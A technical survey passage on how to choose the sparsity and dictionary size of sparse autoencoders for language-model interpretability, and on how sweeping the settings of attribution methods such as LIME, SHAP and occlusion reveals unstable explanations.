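A later study reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, asked whether a latent that is active for a text stays active when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. They call the probability that it does the latent's sensitivity. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$, using three random seeds for each. The table gives averages over dictionary sizes for rare latents, which they define as those active between 0.5% and 5% of the time:

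| $k$ | Sensitivity of rare latents | Inputs with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Dictionary size made a difference of only about 0.02. With the largest dictionary, the reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as $k$ rose, so here too the error was a poor guide to the quality of the latents.

The last column suggests why sensitivity fell. TopK keeps only the $k$ latents with the highest scores. At a higher $k$, the scores on either side of the cutoff are closer together, so a slight rewording can change which latents are kept. After rewording, 94% of the active latents closest to the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

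These results don't settle whether a lower L0 gives more accurate latents. Huang and colleagues did not estimate the correct L0 for GPT-2. If it is below 32, their findings agree with those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, because all three values would be too high. Sensitivity is also an incomplete measure of quality. A latent that was active for every text would have a perfect score, while one that tracks a particular word should be inactive when the word is missing, which can lower its score. In the same study, SAEs trained on only 200,000 tokens had higher sensitivity for rare latents (about 0.80) than SAEs trained on 10 million, though it's unlikely that the barely trained SAEs had better latents.

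The study shows that weakly active latents in a TopK SAE are unreliable, and that there are more of them at high $k$. A user who needs a high L0 can allow for this by checking how far a latent's score is above the cutoff, not just whether the latent is active. Huang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem in training by penalising SAEs when rewording the text pushed an active latent below competing latents. This raised the sensitivity of rare latents by about 9 percentage points with little change in reconstruction.

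### SAEs that choose their own sparsity

Several designs are meant to set the sparsity automatically. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) bases one, the top-AFA SAE, on Pythagoras's theorem. If an activation $z$ is a weighted sum of features at right angles, each of length one, then the vector of feature strengths $f$ has the same length as the activation, $\lVert f\rVert_2 = \lVert z\rVert_2$. The top-AFA SAE activates its strongest latents one after another until their combined length matches that of the activation. For a token containing both $e_1$ and $e_2$, the length is $\sqrt{2}$, so one latent with a strength of 1 is not enough and the SAE adds a second.

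Real dictionaries have many more directions than dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. Lee and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\lVert z\rVert_2^2}{1+\varepsilon(h-1)} \;\le\; \lVert f\rVert_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{\lVert z\rVert_2^2}{1-\varepsilon(h-1)} ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest cosine between any two of the $h$ directions. This guarantee has no force at the sizes they used. With 12,288 latents, the upper limit holds only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00008, but among that many directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, some pair must have a cosine of at least 0.035. Matching the lengths might still work as a rule of thumb, but it doesn't rule out mixing. The mixed latent $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ also matches the length of $e_1+e_2$ exactly, with a single activation of $\sqrt{2}$.

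Top-AFA reconstructed activations better than TopK and BatchTopK in two of the three GPT-2 layers tested, but only with an extra loss term whose coefficient was 1/32. Other coefficients made it worse than TopK, so the user has to choose this coefficient instead of the number of active latents. Top-AFA may also produce much less sparse SAEs. In a comparison in *ClasSAE* (2026), it produced about 1,184 active latents, while the researchers had set most of the other types to about 380.

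*AdaptiveK* (2025) uses the model's activation to estimate how complex a text is, and allows more latents for more complex texts. This relaxes TopK's fixed limit, but the user still has to choose the smallest and largest $k$, which mostly determine the average.

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) keeps TopK and adds a sparsity penalty. Among the penalty coefficients that let the SAE reconstruct at least as well as one without the penalty, it selects the one whose latents score highest for responding to a single concept. This rule is sensible if $k$ is high enough, but if $k$ is too low, the reconstruction requirement could exclude the better latents, as it would exclude the correct dictionary in the two-feature example.

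Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried lowering L0 automatically during training until $c_{\text{dec}}$ stopped falling. This worked well on artificial data, but in language models the method itself needed a lot of tuning, partly because $c_{\text{dec}}$ is nearly flat around the L0 it is meant to find.

### A procedure for choosing L0

These results support the following procedure for someone who can train several SAEs.

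1. Fix the model, layer, training data and dictionary size first, because the best L0 can change with any of them.

2. Use BatchTopK or JumpReLU. With an L1 penalty, changing L0 also changes the amount of shrinkage. If the SAE has a penalty coefficient, adjust it during training to reach a target L0, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did for their benchmark.

3. Train at widely spaced values, such as 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, with at least two random seeds each. This is affordable for small models. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reports 17 hours on two graphics processors for 30 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. If L0 changes during training, start high and lower it.

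4. Record how many latents are actually active. In a TopK SAE, $k$ is only an upper limit, because latents with negative scores stay off, and Huang and colleagues found that this happens often at high $k$.

5. Plot $c_{\text{dec}}$ against L0 and discard the values below the bend, where similarity climbs steeply. If there is no visible bend, the measure can't guide the choice.

6. Choose among the remaining values by testing the SAE on the intended task. With labelled examples, use sparse probing on concepts close to the ones of interest. Without them, read a random sample of each SAE's latents, including texts that activate them weakly, and look for unrelated subjects in the same latent.

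7. Before relying on a particular latent, reword some of the texts that activate it and check that it stays active. Then look for a latent with a similar direction in the SAEs at the neighbouring values of L0. If there is none, the latent may be a product of the setting.

Someone who can only download SAEs can still do most of this, because $c_{\text{dec}}$ requires only the decoder. If a model has published SAEs of the same type and size at several sparsities, comparing the sparsest with a denser one is worthwhile before choosing it, even though the sparsest is usually the easiest to read.

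## Choosing the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes an SAE's dictionary size from the number of features the model has. The user has to choose the size without knowing that number. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), for instance, used a dictionary four times the activation's length, with an L0 near 50. A larger dictionary reconstructs activations more accurately and covers more concepts, but it also changes the latents for concepts that a smaller one already covered.

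### Splitting

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, for latents that identify a token's first letter. One SAE with about 16,000 latents had one latent for tokens starting with "L" and another for tokens starting with "l". This is feature splitting, in which several specific latents replace a general one. It does little harm if the user notices it, because the two latents together still identify the letter.

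Splitting has no natural end. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains why for SAEs with an L1 penalty. Suppose a token contains two features at right angles, each with a strength of 1. Two latents, one for each feature, can reconstruct it with activations that sum to 2. A single latent in their combined direction can reconstruct it equally well with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, so the penalty is lower. With enough latents, an optimal solution has a separate latent for every data point.

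The same incentive can merge independent concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one needs to be active, but no latent stands for "blue" or "square" on its own.

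### Absorption

Another SAE in Gemma Scope has a latent that appears to detect tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It is active on most such tokens but not on "short", where a latent for that word is active instead. Chanin and colleagues compared both latents with a linear probe, a simple classifier they trained on the model's activations to recognise first letters. The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active, so the two latents added similar amounts of that direction. Switching off the "short" latent affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent, switching it off had no significant effect.

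They call this feature absorption. The specific latent activates in place of the general one on some inputs, and nobody would discover this by reading the texts that activate the general latent most strongly. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It became more common as dictionaries grew and as L0 fell, but no combination of size and sparsity removed it.

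### Hedging

Small dictionaries have a different problem. Their latents can contain parts of features that have no latent of their own. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this by adding one latent to a trained SAE that had 8,192 latents and read layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. After further training, the new latent was active on references to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent that had lost the most of the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use to link stylesheets and other files. The "rel" latent had therefore contained some of the CSS feature before the SAE had a latent for it.

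In feature hedging, an SAE can lower its reconstruction error by mixing part of a feature that has no latent of its own into the latents of related features. To measure this, the researchers added 64 latents to SAEs of many sizes and calculated how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions, beyond what chance would produce. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried. L0 had a much smaller effect than dictionary size.

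### Why curing one can worsen the other

Both papers trained SAEs on artificial data in which one feature occurs only together with another. Let the general feature, "starts with S", be present in 25% of tokens and the specific one, "short", in 5%. Both have a strength of 1, and their directions are at right angles. These are the expected errors and numbers of active latents for four possible dictionaries, ignoring bias terms:

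| Dictionary | Expected error | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|
| One latent: "starts with S" | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| One latent: "starts with S" plus a little "short" | 0.038 | 0.25 |
| Two latents: "starts with S" and "short" | 0 | 0.30 |
| Two latents: "starts with S, except short" and "short, which starts with S" | 0 | 0.25 |

When the SAE has only one latent, training favours the hedged version because its error is lower. The best direction contains 0.24 of "short" for every 1 of "starts with S", which matches the ratio of about a quarter in the trained SAE. Adding a second latent removes the hedging, but training then favours the absorbed pair, which reconstructs everything perfectly with fewer active latents than the correct pair.

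A stronger L1 penalty does not help with the single latent, because mixing in some of "short" doesn't make that latent active more often. With two latents, the penalty causes the absorption.

The dilemma is worst for features that form a hierarchy. When the two features tended to occur together or apart but didn't form a hierarchy, an SAE with a latent for each learned both correctly. But hierarchies are common in language, and real dictionaries probably have fewer latents than the model has features. The same SAE can therefore show absorption among the features that have latents and hedging caused by those that don't.

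### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a unique, complete set of units that cannot be divided further. Leask and colleagues call these canonical units. To test this, they trained eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and also used two SAEs from Gemma Scope.

Their first method, stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, it supplies information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the latent repeats information the smaller SAE already has, so the researchers swap it in for its counterparts there instead of adding it. Testing every combination would take too long, so for GPT-2 they classed a latent as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By that rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in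 the second-smallest SAE were new compared with the smallest, which means the smallest dictionary was incomplete. One of the new latents was active on the phrase "make sure", for which the smallest SAE had nothing similar.

The second method tests whether latents can be divided. Leask and colleagues trained another SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the 49,152-latent dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to describe each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

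The stitching result is strong evidence that small dictionaries miss things. The meta-SAE is weaker evidence about what the model itself uses. It explained only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions, so the "Einstein" latent may contain information that its listed parts leave out. Changing the meta-SAE's own size or sparsity could also give different parts. Leask and colleagues conclude that making SAEs larger is unlikely to find canonical units, but they don't rule out that such units exist. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

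### Training the same dictionary twice

Even at a fixed size, an SAE's latents depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed.

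Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with one in the other to maximize the average similarity. They ran it separately for the encoder and the decoder, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight.

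Overlap fell as the dictionary grew and as more latents were active, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty also overlapped more than TopK SAEs. According to Paulo and Belrose, earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs, which helps explain why they found more agreement between runs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for example, found its training runs robust to the seed, but it compared only two seeds.

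A latent that appears in only one of two SAEs can still be easy to interpret. One Pythia latent was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The latent matched with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and was active on fragments of words, often in other languages. A clear description is therefore poor evidence that another training run would find the same latent.

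In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined what the unstable latents contain. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and calculated how often each latent reappeared in the other SAEs. The average was about 75%, much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the dictionaries were half the size, the model was different, and a match required similarity only in the decoder. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

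Removing some of the latents that reappeared damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number roughly compensates for how rarely unstable latents are active. Descriptions of unstable latents were also more likely to mention fragments of words (39%, against 11% for latents that reappeared).

As a group, however, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions differed, so they were not just noise. In such a region, an SAE can reliably show that the model represents something without showing how that representation divides into concepts.

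### What follows for claims about features

These findings limit what a researcher can mean by "the model has a feature for X". Finding a latent for X supports only the claim that an SAE of a certain size, sparsity and seed has a latent that is active on certain examples of X. To say that X is more than a product of those choices, the researcher should find a similar latent in SAEs with other seeds and sizes. To say that the model uses X, they also need to change the latent and observe the expected change in the model's behaviour.

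Even then, the latent may not activate on exactly the inputs where the concept applies. Someone relying on the S latent could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent "short" as starting with S. A missing latent also doesn't show that the model lacks a concept, since 657 latents appeared with the first doubling of the GPT-2 dictionary. And a latent that recurs may not be a basic unit, because the SAE may combine the same simpler concepts every time.

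Gemma Scope is poorly suited to testing whether similar latents recur across SAEs. Its developers told Paulo and Belrose that they started every SAE in the collection from the same random seed, so similar latents in two of its SAEs may partly reflect their common starting point.

### Choosing by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a rule that covers size and sparsity together. They treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone who already has the decoder, and prefer the SAE with the shortest messages. For each active latent, the sender has to state which of the $D$ latents it is, which takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and how strong it is, which takes $B$ bits. The length of the message for one token is therefore at most about

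$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D) .$$

For a published GPT-2 SAE with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation directly would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary at the other extreme would have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculated 13,993 bits for it, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets. Adding them, as in the formula, gives about 2,006 bits. The ordinary SAE still has the shortest message, but by a much smaller margin, and it has the advantage of not having to reconstruct the activation perfectly.

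Under this formula, doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active latent, so going from 25,000 to 50,000 latents shortens the message only if L0 falls from 65 to 62 or lower. With a million latents, L0 would have to fall to about 52. In both cases, the reconstruction must be as good as before.

The main practical objection concerns that last condition. An SAE with no active latents has a message of length zero, so description lengths are only comparable between SAEs that reconstruct about equally well. For example, the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues with 3,072 and 98,304 latents both have an L0 of about 43, and the formula gives roughly 790 and 1,040 bits. But the smaller one has an error of 1.89 and the larger one 1.14, so these lengths don't show which is better. The user has to fix an acceptable error and find the L0 that meets it at every size before comparing lengths. Ayonrinde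 and colleagues acknowledge that such a sweep can take a lot of compute. The acceptable error is also a new setting, and a different value could favour a different size.

They tried the procedure on images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with nearly equal error, the largest dictionaries had latents that looked like whole digits, and the smallest had latents for dots and small fragments. A dictionary between these sizes gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes. This is encouraging, but strokes are an obvious natural part of a digit, and it's less clear what the equivalent would be in a language model.

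A short description doesn't rule out absorption either. Ayonrinde and colleagues also give a more exact measure of description length, based on how predictable each latent is. In the example of "starts with S" and "short", stating which latents are active takes an average of 1.10 bits per token with the correct pair and 1.01 with the absorbed pair, so choosing the shorter description gives the wrong pair. The correct pair has the shorter description, at 0.99 bits, only if the code leaves out "short" whenever "starts with S" is inactive. This requires the SAE to represent the hierarchy explicitly.

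### Training several sizes at once

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are a way to avoid choosing a single size. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 65,536 latents in which the first 2,048 also had to reconstruct the activation by themselves, as did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. Apart from a small term that revives unused latents, the loss is

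$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes, $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and every $\beta_m$ is 1 in the original version.

This discourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first latents and "short" comes later. If the "starts with S" latent were inactive on the token "short", the inner dictionary's error on that token would be 2 instead of 1. On Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs of the same size. They also needed one latent per first letter instead of three. But they explained 70% of the variation in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

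But the inner dictionaries are small, so they hedge. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving them less weight through $\beta_m$. In an artificial example with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level made hedging and absorption almost cancel out. On Gemma-2-2b, setting each level's weight to about three quarters of the next larger level's did better on several tests than both equal weights and an ordinary SAE. Higher weights did better on one test, however, and no single set of weights suits every feature.

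Matryoshka training thus replaces the choice of one size with a choice of several sizes and weights. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that this training also doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across runs with different seeds or across levels of sparsity.

### Comparing sizes on a set of tests

*SAEBench* trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. It also tested Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents. Most earlier work had kept L0 between 20 and 200, where researchers had found the most interpretable latents. *SAEBench* covered a wider range to study the effects of sparsity.

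As dictionaries grew, reconstruction improved and a language model's descriptions of individual latents became more accurate. But absorption got worse for almost every type of SAE, and most types became less able to isolate an unwanted association, such as the one between nurses and women, in a few latents. Matryoshka SAEs, however, generally got better at isolating such associations, and their absorption rose only slightly. SAEBench advises against combining the tests into a single score, since any weighting of them would be arbitrary.

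All dictionary sizes were trained on the same amount of data. Larger dictionaries may need more, so undertraining could explain some of their disadvantage. The absorption test also covers only first letters, which are a convenient example but may not be typical.

A more recent study found that the benefit of size depends on the model. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, taught four models facts about fictional authors and then tried to make them forget one author at a time by suppressing the latents most specific to that author. They measured selectivity, which is how much the model's loss rose on the author it should forget, divided by how much it rose on the others. These are averages over all layers:

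| Model | 4K latents | 16K latents | 64K latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.17 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 2.62 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 4.32 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 4.35 | 6.06 |

Hatua and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries help when they separate the latents active for one author from those active for the others. As the dictionary grew, the overlap between the two sets fell from 0.94 to 0.33 in Llama but stayed at about 0.96 in GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 Large fits this explanation less well, because its selectivity increased fivefold although its overlap fell only from 0.90 to 0.80.

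The effect is hard to attribute to dictionary size alone. Hatua and colleagues used the same training settings for every dictionary, so L0 may have changed with size. They also suppressed between 50 and 500 latents at every size, and 500 is 12% of the smallest dictionary but less than 1% of the largest. Altering a smaller share of the dictionary could by itself do less damage to the other authors.

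Other recent studies chose a size by looking for the point where adding latents stops helping. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which examines models that outline structures in medical images, compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times the activation's length and chose 16, because the smallest had vague latents and the largest had many dead ones (latents that are never active). *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026), which studies networks that store images, tried four sizes with five values of $k$. Reconstruction barely improved beyond 2,048 latents, but the study chose 4,096 because at that size the latents covered smaller areas of the image and at least 85% of them were still in use. Dead latents are a good sign that a dictionary is too large for its training, but their absence doesn't show that the latents are right.

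### Choosing a size for a purpose

A good first step in finding a known concept is to train a linear probe on labelled examples. The probe may be enough if the only question is whether the model's activations contain the concept, and no Gemma Scope SAE matched a probe at recognising first letters. If an SAE is still useful, for example to see which other concepts are involved, a moderate size such as 16,000 latents is a good starting point to compare with a larger one. The better size is the one that needs the fewest latents to come close to the probe's accuracy. The examples that the probe recognises and the latents miss are worth checking, because absorption shows up there. A Matryoshka SAE is a good first choice for a general concept.

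A good way to list unknown concepts is to train the largest dictionary that the training data can support without many dead latents, and to repeat the training with several seeds. The next step is to pool the latents from all runs, merge those with a cosine similarity above 0.7, and record how many runs found each one. It also helps to add a smaller dictionary to the pool, since it may have general latents that the larger one has split. The list will still be incomplete, and latents that only one run found are best treated as leads to check.

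The best dictionary size for steering is the one that has the intended effect on the model's output with the smallest side effects. A hedged latent also pushes the model towards a related concept, and strengthening an absorbing latent such as "short" also strengthens "starts with S". A fair comparison uses dictionaries with a similar L0 and adjusts the strength of the intervention so that each has the same effect on the target. The results of Hatua and colleagues are a reason to include a large dictionary for larger models. A method without an SAE is also worth including, since *Feature Hedging* cites evidence that simpler baselines do better at steering.

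## Sweeping the settings to see what changes

Choosing a setting to suit a question usually leaves several acceptable values, such as similar colours or patch sizes. A sweep runs the method across these values and compares the explanations, so the user can see which conclusions depend on an arbitrary choice.

### Designing a sweep

The user first lists every setting, including those the software fills in by default. For attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* identifies five choices to look for: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference, the path from the reference to the input, the distribution of altered inputs, and, for methods that pass credit backwards through a network, the quantity they pass. The list should also include sample sizes and the random seed.

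Next, the user fixes a range for each setting before seeing any explanations. The range should include only values that fit the question, so a sweep about the flame of the match would include patches slightly smaller or larger than the flame, but not one that covers the whole match.

The user then runs the method several times at each value, changing only the random seed, and compares the results. The right measure depends on how people will use the explanation:

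| Measure | What it compares | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | The order of all the parts | Changes among many unimportant parts can dominate |
| Image similarity, such as SSIM | The brightness, contrast and structure of two heatmaps | Can reward shared outlines, such as superpixel borders |
| Top-item overlap | Which parts are on both lists | Ignores order and exaggerates near-ties |

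Whether explanations look stable can depend on the measure used. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on the same models and inputs with five random samples of 100 background rows. The numerical distance between two runs almost never exceeded the level they calculated for random attributions. But for a neural network trained on one set of credit records, 49% of comparisons between top-three lists showed more disagreement than the lowest level they obtained by shuffling rankings. On the same data, the feature that usually ranked first for an applicant did not rank first in about 30% of runs. Small numerical changes can reorder attributions that are nearly equal, so someone who plans to show an applicant the top three reasons should measure the stability of the top three.

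### Separating noise from the effect of a setting

Suppose a user runs LIME on the photograph of the match with two replacements, black and mean colour, and five seeds for each. In this invented example, two explanations that differ only in their seed share 90% of their top five patches on average, and two with different replacements share 40%. Using more altered copies could raise the 90% to 100%, but the 40% would barely change, because little of that disagreement is noise. The user has to decide which replacement fits the question or report both results.

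If explanations from different seeds overlapped by only 45%, the sweep would show little about the replacement, and the right remedy would be more copies. The overlap also needs to be compared with chance. Two random top-five lists share 10% of their entries on average when there are 50 patches, but 50% when there are only 10 features, so an overlap of 40% would be worse than chance with 10 features.

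For a single number, such as the attribution of the flame, the user can calculate two spreads. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025), a study of privacy in language models, does this for training runs. The seed spread is the standard deviation between seeds at each value of the setting, averaged over the values. The setting spread is the standard deviation between the averages at each value. With only $n$ seeds per value, those averages still contain some noise:

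$$\text{variance of the averages} \approx \sigma_{\text{setting}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{n} .$$

If results have a spread of 0.06 across seeds, averages over four seeds would still have a spread of about 0.03 when the setting being changed has no effect.

Changing one setting at a time can miss interactions. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) swept methods that estimate which training examples influenced a model's output, and found that the value of one setting could change how much another mattered. For example, the method in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), which explains why a model treats two inputs as similar, needs more masks when the grid of masks is finer. A user who refines the grid without adding masks may mistake the extra noise for an effect of the grid. For two settings with four values each, changing one at a time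 from the defaults takes 7 combinations, while testing every combination takes 16, which is often feasible. With many settings, testing a random selection of combinations is a reasonable compromise.

### The study by Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen

Bansal and colleagues ran what they describe as the first systematic study of how attributions change with their settings. They tested seven methods: plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and Meaningful Perturbation. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest area of an image that, when blurred, stops the classifier from predicting the original class. They used two ordinary classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and a robust version of each, trained to resist small adversarial changes to pixels. All four classified the 1,735 test photographs correctly.

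They compared heatmaps directly and also scored them by insertion, deletion and localisation error (how badly a heatmap locates the main object). The table gives some of their results. SSIM is 1 for identical heatmaps, and the spreads are standard deviations computed for each photograph, then averaged over all the photographs.

| What varied | SSIM, ResNet-50 | SSIM, robust ResNet-50 | Localisation spread, ResNet-50 | Insertion spread, ResNet-50 |
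|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad samples, 50 to 800 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Occlusion patch, 52 to 54 pixels | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Occlusion patch, 5 to 53 pixels | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| LIME seed | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Meaningful Perturbation seed | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Across the settings in the table, explanation scores varied 2.4 times less on average for robust classifiers than for non-robust ones. Stability therefore depends on the model as well as the method, so a sweep on one model is weak evidence about another.

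### Occlusion patches

To test the effect of patch size, Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball on a plain background of 224 by 224 pixels. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank heatmaps, because covering so little of the ball barely changed the prediction. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the heatmaps from large patches highlighted an area bigger than the ball.

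The second result occurs because occlusion records the drop in probability on the heatmap at the centre of the patch. A 53-pixel patch completely hides a 19-pixel ball whenever the patch's centre lies within a square 35 pixels wide, so the highlighted area can be almost twice as wide as the ball.

Both heatmaps are correct. The blank one shows that the classifier can do without any single 29-pixel piece of the large ball, and the wide square shows where a 53-pixel patch would hide the small ball. They mislead only a reader who takes them for outlines of the evidence. Bansal and colleagues nevertheless treat both results as errors, as they do all sensitivity to settings.

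Bansal and colleagues' test of a one-pixel change is a better example of a fault, since nobody's question depends on whether the patch is 53 or 54 pixels. The heatmaps hardly changed between 52, 53 and 54 pixels, but the localisation error had a standard deviation of 0.09 for GoogLeNet and 0.12 for ResNet-50. These are about a quarter of the average errors, which were 0.35 and 0.46. The paper describes the variation as about 10% of the average error, but it is about 10 percentage points. Part of the cause may be that localisation tests usually draw a box around the highlighted area and count it as right or wrong, so a tiny change in the heatmap can turn a near miss into a success.

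### SmoothGrad samples and optimisation steps

SmoothGrad heatmaps look settled after about 50 samples, but Bansal and colleagues found that individual pixel values were still changing for ordinary classifiers. The heatmaps for robust classifiers barely changed.

Bansal and colleagues also compared SmoothGrad heatmaps for the ordinary ResNet-50 with plain gradient heatmaps for the robust one. As the number of samples grew, the heatmaps became more alike, until their similarity was about 1.4 times what it had been without smoothing. They warn that a user could wrongly conclude that the two models work the same way.

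The two models' heatmaps probably look alike because the robust model's plain gradients are already smooth, and smooth heatmaps of the same object tend to be similar. Using more samples doesn't make SmoothGrad a worse estimate for the ordinary model. Anyone comparing models should use the same method and settings for both, and should not treat similar heatmaps as evidence of similar reasoning.

Meaningful Perturbation has a more serious problem, because running it for more steps doesn't always stabilize the heatmap. For a photograph of a studio couch, the heatmap for ResNet-50 was stable at step 209, noisy at steps 289, 309 and 319, stable again at 379 and 409, and noisy at 449. The default is 300 steps, so a user who stopped slightly earlier or later could get a different explanation. The heatmap for the robust version of ResNet-50 settled within about ten steps. Sweeping over stopping points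 reveals this instability, which wouldn't be visible in a single long run.

### How averages over a dataset hide instability

Bansal and colleagues also asked which settings had the largest effect on average scores. Changing the number of superpixels in LIME moved the average insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed. For Meaningful Perturbation, the number of steps had 74 times the effect of the seed, and the blur radius had 16.6 times the effect of the seed.

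These ratios understate how much the seed matters to someone reading a single explanation, because they compare averages over all 1,735 photographs. A new seed raises the scores of some photographs and lowers others, so the changes almost cancel out in the average. For a single photograph, changing the LIME seed moved the insertion score by about 0.043. If the changes are independent, averaging over 1,735 photographs divides this by $\sqrt{1735}$, or about 42, which leaves 0.001. An effect 130.5 times as large is about 0.14, only about three times the seed's effect on one photograph.

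The same thing happens when researchers score SAE latents. One language model writes a description of a latent, and another tests how well the description predicts where the latent is active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording. On one test, the average score for SAE latents from Pythia-160M stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four collections of text. But the top ten latents under one random draw overlapped with the top ten under another about as much as chance would predict, so a researcher who picked the top ten for further study would mostly be picking latents that scored well by luck.

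Some of this variation is meaningful. As van der Ben and colleagues point out, a latent that scores well on encyclopedia articles and badly on computer code may be specialised. Variation from the random draw can't be interpreted this way. Specialisation also can't easily explain why even two similar collections of general web text produced very different top tens.

### Later sweeps

Settings don't always matter much. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series*, tested eight ways of cutting a time series into segments and two backgrounds, on five datasets and four classifiers. In most cases these choices made little difference to the scores, and cutting the series into equal lengths worked as well as more elaborate methods. The number of segments mattered more than where the cuts fell. Exceptions included a neural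 network trained on the brightness of stars. However, they compared aggregate scores for each dataset and classifier, so individual explanations may have changed more than the scores did.

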